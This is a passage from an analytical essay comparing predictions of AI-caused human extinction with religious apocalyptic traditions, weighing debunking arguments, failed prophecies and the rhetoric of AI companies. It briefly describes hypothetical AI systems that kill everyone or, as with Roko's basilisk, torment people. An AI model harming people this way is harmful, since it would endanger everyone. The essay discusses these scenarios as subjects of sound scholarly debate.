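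The researchers searched for texts that combined AI with terms such as "apocalypse" and "doomsday", then chose those that showed the rhetoric they wanted to examine. They acknowledge that the selection isn't comprehensive. Such a search will find apocalyptic language however rare it is, and they had no comparison group. They hear prophecy when Sam Altman talks about what "we'll see in the coming years", and answer the objection that this is ordinary phrasing by saying that it matters who is speaking. But central bankers also have authority and talk this way about inflation. When Harari denies being a prophet, the researchers note that the prophet Amos denied it too. If claiming the role and refusing it both count as signs of it, almost anyone who warns the public about AI could be called a prophet.

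Close reading can help explain why a warning grips people and why interviewers treat a chief executive as a seer, but it can't show that Yudkowsky believes his warning because it follows an old template, or whether the warning is true. Lagerkvist and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They conclude that time may or may not reveal the true AI prophets.

### What the stories share

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci drew a more exact comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). He identified three main elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, longing for a new, heavenly one, and purified bodies to live in there. He found all three in popular books about robots and AI. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) describes how the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil treat the body as a hindrance to the mind, expect evolution to produce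 transcendent machines, and promise that people will escape death by uploading their minds. They also expect to resurrect the dead by simulating them.

Geraci's "apocalyptic AI" is therefore a story of salvation. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, extends the comparison to doom with a six-stage template: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. To fill all six stages, Thelot has to take the utopia from optimists like Kurzweil and the threat from pessimists like Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that humanity will go extinct if somebody builds superintelligence with present methods, so their story ends at the fourth stage, without a rescue or a utopia.

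| Feature | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A power far above humans | God | Superintelligent machines | Superintelligence |
| A sudden break in history | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source of the knowledge | Revelation | Trends in technology | Arguments about AI |
| Can people prevent it? | No | No | Yes, by not building it |
| A final judgment | Yes | No | No |
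| Who is saved? | The righteous | Uploaded minds, perhaps the dead too | Nobody |
| A perfected world | Yes | Yes | No |

Religion News Service points out that religious and AI doomsaying both tend to be conditional, with at least some people spared if they are faithful or if humanity aligns AI. But believers and skeptics would share the same fate whether or not AI is aligned, so AI doom has no equivalent of the faithful who are saved. Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from the website Less Wrong, is closer to a last judgment than the superintelligence in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which is indifferent to what people deserve. The basilisk is a future AI that torments people who knew it might exist and didn't help to build it. The anthropologist Beth Singler, interviewed in Farsight's *Deus in Machina*, gives it as an example of AI as an "eternal tormentor".

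The near-certain claim lacks most of what defines an apocalypse, including the consolation, as Moynihan's contrast between apocalypse and extinction would suggest. It has more in common with Jeremiah's warnings, which people could heed. Lagerkvist and colleagues draw on both the apocalyptic and prophetic traditions, although Buber thought them nearly opposite.

### A stolen idea or an inherited question?

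Philosophers had a similar dispute about the modern belief in progress, and Moynihan applies it to AI. In 1949 Karl Löwith argued that this belief was only Christian eschatology, the doctrine of the last things, in secular form. Christians had expected history to reach a goal because God was directing it. In Löwith's view, modern thinkers dropped God but kept the goal, which they no longer had grounds to expect. Moynihan calls this argument "genealogical undermining", an attempt to discredit an idea by exposing its irrational origins. The charge was serious because modern thinkers prided themselves on having broken with dogma.

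Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that the idea of progress had a source of its own. As the apocalypse repeatedly failed to arrive, people began to see history as something they made themselves, through accumulating discoveries and inventions. Blumenberg considered this modest idea of progress legitimate. But Christianity had also taught Europeans to expect an answer about where history as a whole was going. When they lost faith in the Christian answer, they still wanted one, so they stretched the idea of progress until it seemed to reveal history's final purpose. Blumenberg thought that progress had "reoccupied" the place of the Christian answer, and he blamed this overextension mostly on Christianity for having created the demand.

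Applied to AI, Löwith's argument would be that near-certain doom is the Last Judgment without God. Belief in God justified certainty about the end, so anyone who gives up that belief and stays certain has kept a conclusion without its premise. This is a good objection to someone with no other premises. It works fairly well against Kurzweil, who relies on a "Law of Accelerating Returns" to guarantee the future, much as believers relied on providence. Yudkowsky and Soares have other premises, about how training shapes an AI's goals and what a capable agent would do with them. Those premises may be wrong, but they don't come from apocalyptic religion.

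Blumenberg's argument is more useful because it allows for a sound idea that people have stretched too far. Anyone who has watched software do something its makers didn't intend can worry about a much more powerful system doing the same. The question of how human history ends is far older, and a person who feels it must have an answer may turn "this could kill us" into "this will almost certainly kill everyone". If religion has distorted the near-certain claim, the distortion is most likely in how certain it is and in its prediction that everyone will die.

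Moynihan, who sides with Blumenberg, thinks fears of extinction are legitimate but dangerously well suited to filling the gap left by religion. He suspects he overreached in this way himself at the end of his book on the history of human extinction. He sees the same temptation in the hope that an aligned AI will settle every question and bring history to a perfect end.

Some likenesses may have arisen because people who face the same problem often think alike, whether or not they share a tradition. Moynihan describes how late medieval theologians distinguished between everything an all-powerful God could do and the narrower range of things he actually does. Researchers similarly distinguish between what a superintelligence could do and what an aligned one would do. Engineers who had never heard of those theologians would need that distinction as soon as they imagined a machine much more powerful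 than themselves.

### When an origin counts against a belief

Rejecting a claim merely because of its origin is called the genetic fallacy. The astronomer Johannes Kepler believed that God had designed the heavens geometrically, which led him to propose, wrongly, that five regular solids determined the spacing of the planets. The same faith kept him working until he discovered that planets move in ellipses. Since both ideas had the same religious motive, astronomers could tell which was right only by comparing them with observations.

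Origins can matter in another way. A debunking argument tries to show that a person would hold a belief whether or not it was true:

1. Some process, such as fear or a familiar story, led the person to the belief.
2. The process would have led there even if the belief were false.
3. So the fact that the person holds the belief is no evidence for it.

If the debunking argument succeeds, listeners should ignore the person's confidence but still consider any other evidence. Suppose the published case for doom convinces a reader that superintelligence would be 40% likely to kill everyone. The reader then learns that Yudkowsky is nearly certain of this after decades of study, and judges that he would be four times as likely to become so certain if the claim were true as if it were false. The odds rise from 2:3 to 8:3, or about 73%. If a critic then shows that Yudkowsky would have become certain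 either way, the reader should return to 40% but go no lower, because that estimate never depended on his judgment.

This limits the comparison with religion, but the comparison is still important because evidence that a familiar story has influenced Yudkowsky and Soares's judgment would be a reason to defer less to their years of experience.

The debunker has to provide such evidence, but most critics provide only a plausible motive. Watkins attributes Yudkowsky's prediction of doom to his fear of death. But Watkins also reports that Yudkowsky first welcomed superintelligence, then thought people could make it safe, and only later decided that it would kill them. Farrell (2026), reviewing Adam Becker's critical book *More Everything Forever* in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, likewise mentions that Yudkowsky's ambitions for humanity include perfect health and immortality. Someone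 who hoped that AI would abolish death had a strong motive *not* to conclude that it would kill everyone. Fear of death could explain either belief, so it doesn't explain why he changed his mind.

A familiar story might also make a weak argument feel convincing to readers, in which case even the 40% would be too high. Singler says that old religious ideas reach futurists through "epistemic osmosis", which seems likely enough. She describes her own position as "methodologically agnostic" and doesn't claim that this influence makes the futurists wrong. Geraci's comparison with Japan suggests a way to investigate. He reports that Shinto and Buddhist ideas helped the Japanese welcome robots, and that Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories installed them. If researchers from such backgrounds understood the arguments for doom as well as their Western colleagues did but found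 them much less convincing, the debunkers would have a better case. Neither Geraci nor Lagerkvist and colleagues tested this.

### The record of failed endings

Critics can also argue from the record of failed predictions rather than from psychology. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 failed dates for the apocalypse and concludes that the similarities make AI warnings "of less concern in the making of policy". A rule from the mathematician Laplace shows how strong this argument could be. If something has not happened in any of *n* trials, the rule gives it a 1 in *n* + 2 chance of happening in the next. After 200 failed predictions, that chance is about 0.5%.

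It is hard to decide which predictions of the end of the world should be grouped together. Most of the failed ones came from scripture. Their failure is good evidence that scripture is a poor guide to dates, but much weaker evidence against predictions that people reached by other methods.

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an undergraduate's essay on a forum for effective altruists, proposes a better test. Anyone who predicts the end should show how the prediction differs from the failed ones, and why the difference makes it more credible. Climate scientists pass this test, since all 17 climate models in one review, published between 1970 and 2000, correctly projected warming, and ten got the amount about right. The author thinks AI researchers fail it because they have promised too much since the 1950s, and cites Japan's Fifth Generation project, which cost $850 million and ended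 in disappointment in 1992.

That history is now a weaker argument, because most recent forecasts have underestimated AI. The author's other contrast still holds. Climate scientists project from processes they can already measure, whereas the near-certain claim is about a kind of machine nobody has observed. The claim's defenders can meet the author's first demand by giving an argument instead of a revelation, but they can't yet meet the second, because they have no record of successful predictions about superintelligence.

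The Gospel Coalition (2025), an evangelical website, published an article comparing AI warnings with the end-times predictions its writer grew up with in the 1970s. Charts matched Soviet troop movements to the Book of Ezekiel, and Hal Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth*, which sold more than 35 million copies, led readers to expect Christ's return by about the late 1980s. Believers also worried about a "Beast computer" in Brussels, which turned out to come from a novel. The writer finds the same countdown in talk about AI, but notes that researchers describe the danger precisely and that many of the people giving the warning are building the technology.

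The prophecy charts were precise too, so precision helps the claim only when other people can check the details. The builders' knowledge is more relevant, but the science writer Philip Ball, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), thinks that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. Both could be true, since engineers know more than outsiders about how present systems behave but may also exaggerate the importance of their work. We can't learn much about a superintelligence from either point.

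Predictions of technological disaster are a closer comparison to predictions of AI extinction than religious prophecies are. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) traces them back to the years after the First World War. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilization, chiefly from the air. Bombers later devastated London, Dresden and Tokyo, but civilization survived. Palladium estimates that the Second World War killed about 7% of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War three centuries earlier. Baldwin was right to fear bombers, but he overestimated the destruction they would cause. Such cases are a reason to doubt that AI will "almost certainly" kill "everyone", but not to ignore the danger.

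Even this record is less clear than it looks. Palladium treats nuclear winter as largely discredited, which many scientists would dispute. It also counts pollution as a failed prediction of doom, while explaining that rich countries cleaned up their air and rivers by requiring new equipment. Warnings may have helped bring about the cleanup. Palladium says that people should judge the reasoning behind each prediction separately from the general trend.

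### A critic of the ideology who fears the race

The philosopher Émile Torres is a fierce critic of the movement that produced the near-certain predictions of extinction. Torres calls their target TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, which aims to overcome the limits of the human body, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026), Torres describes "dangerous ideologies driving current efforts to build a Digital God" and plans to found an institute to oppose them.

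Around 2006, Torres read Kurzweil's estimate that a planet at our stage has "a better than even chance of making it through", and was appalled that anyone would build technology with up to a 50% chance of disaster. Kurzweil's next book persuaded Torres that nobody could stop its development, so they embraced the Singularity, his term for a future of explosively fast technological change, and later worked as his research assistant. Torres now rejects the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and calls the AI race "out-of-control".

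Someone can therefore regard the ideology as a kind of false religion and still want to stop the race to build superintelligence. The first belief can even support the second, because developers who are trying to create a god may accept risks that no ordinary business would take. Thelot treats the religious pattern as a reason for governments to worry less, while Torres treats the ideology as a reason for them to act. The likeness alone isn't enough to show which of them is right, because that depends on what the machines will be able to do.

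### Who fits the pattern best?

Critics who compare AI predictions to apocalyptic religion rarely single out the near-certain ones. Lagerkvist and colleagues list Yudkowsky, Altman, Kurzweil and Geoffrey Hinton among the prophets of AI. The undergraduate's essay is about the philosopher Toby Ord, who gives AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, objects to Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% as well as to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He says the real counterargument concerns "the framing", not the probabilities.

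If the comparison to religion applies equally to someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and someone who puts it at 99%, it can't explain what is wrong with the 99% estimate. It also fits the moderate researchers poorly. Hinton calls such estimates wild guesses, and people don't describe a revelation that way. Ball may be right that the industry has set the terms of the debate, but a government still has to decide how much risk to accept, and it needs some idea of the probabilities to do that.

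The leaders and promoters of AI companies fit the religious pattern better than Yudkowsky does, at least when they describe the future they want. The Immanent Frame's *beginning the intelligence age* (2026) observes that the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto repeats "we believe" like a creed. In 2022 Altman promised that people could cure all diseases, colonize space and "build new realities". A year later, he signed a statement calling for the world to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes tech "prophets" who present a godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Their story has a paradise, a chosen few with special knowledge, and an end that nobody can prevent. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the end is inevitable and think no company knows how to make superintelligence safe.

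Lagerkvist and colleagues argue that apocalyptic talk attracts investment. That argument also fits AI companies much better than an institute that wants to shut down their most advanced work. If sounding like scripture is a reason to distrust a prediction, it counts at least as much against the promised paradise as against the predicted extinction. Without the promise of paradise, companies would find it much harder to justify even a 10% risk of extinction.
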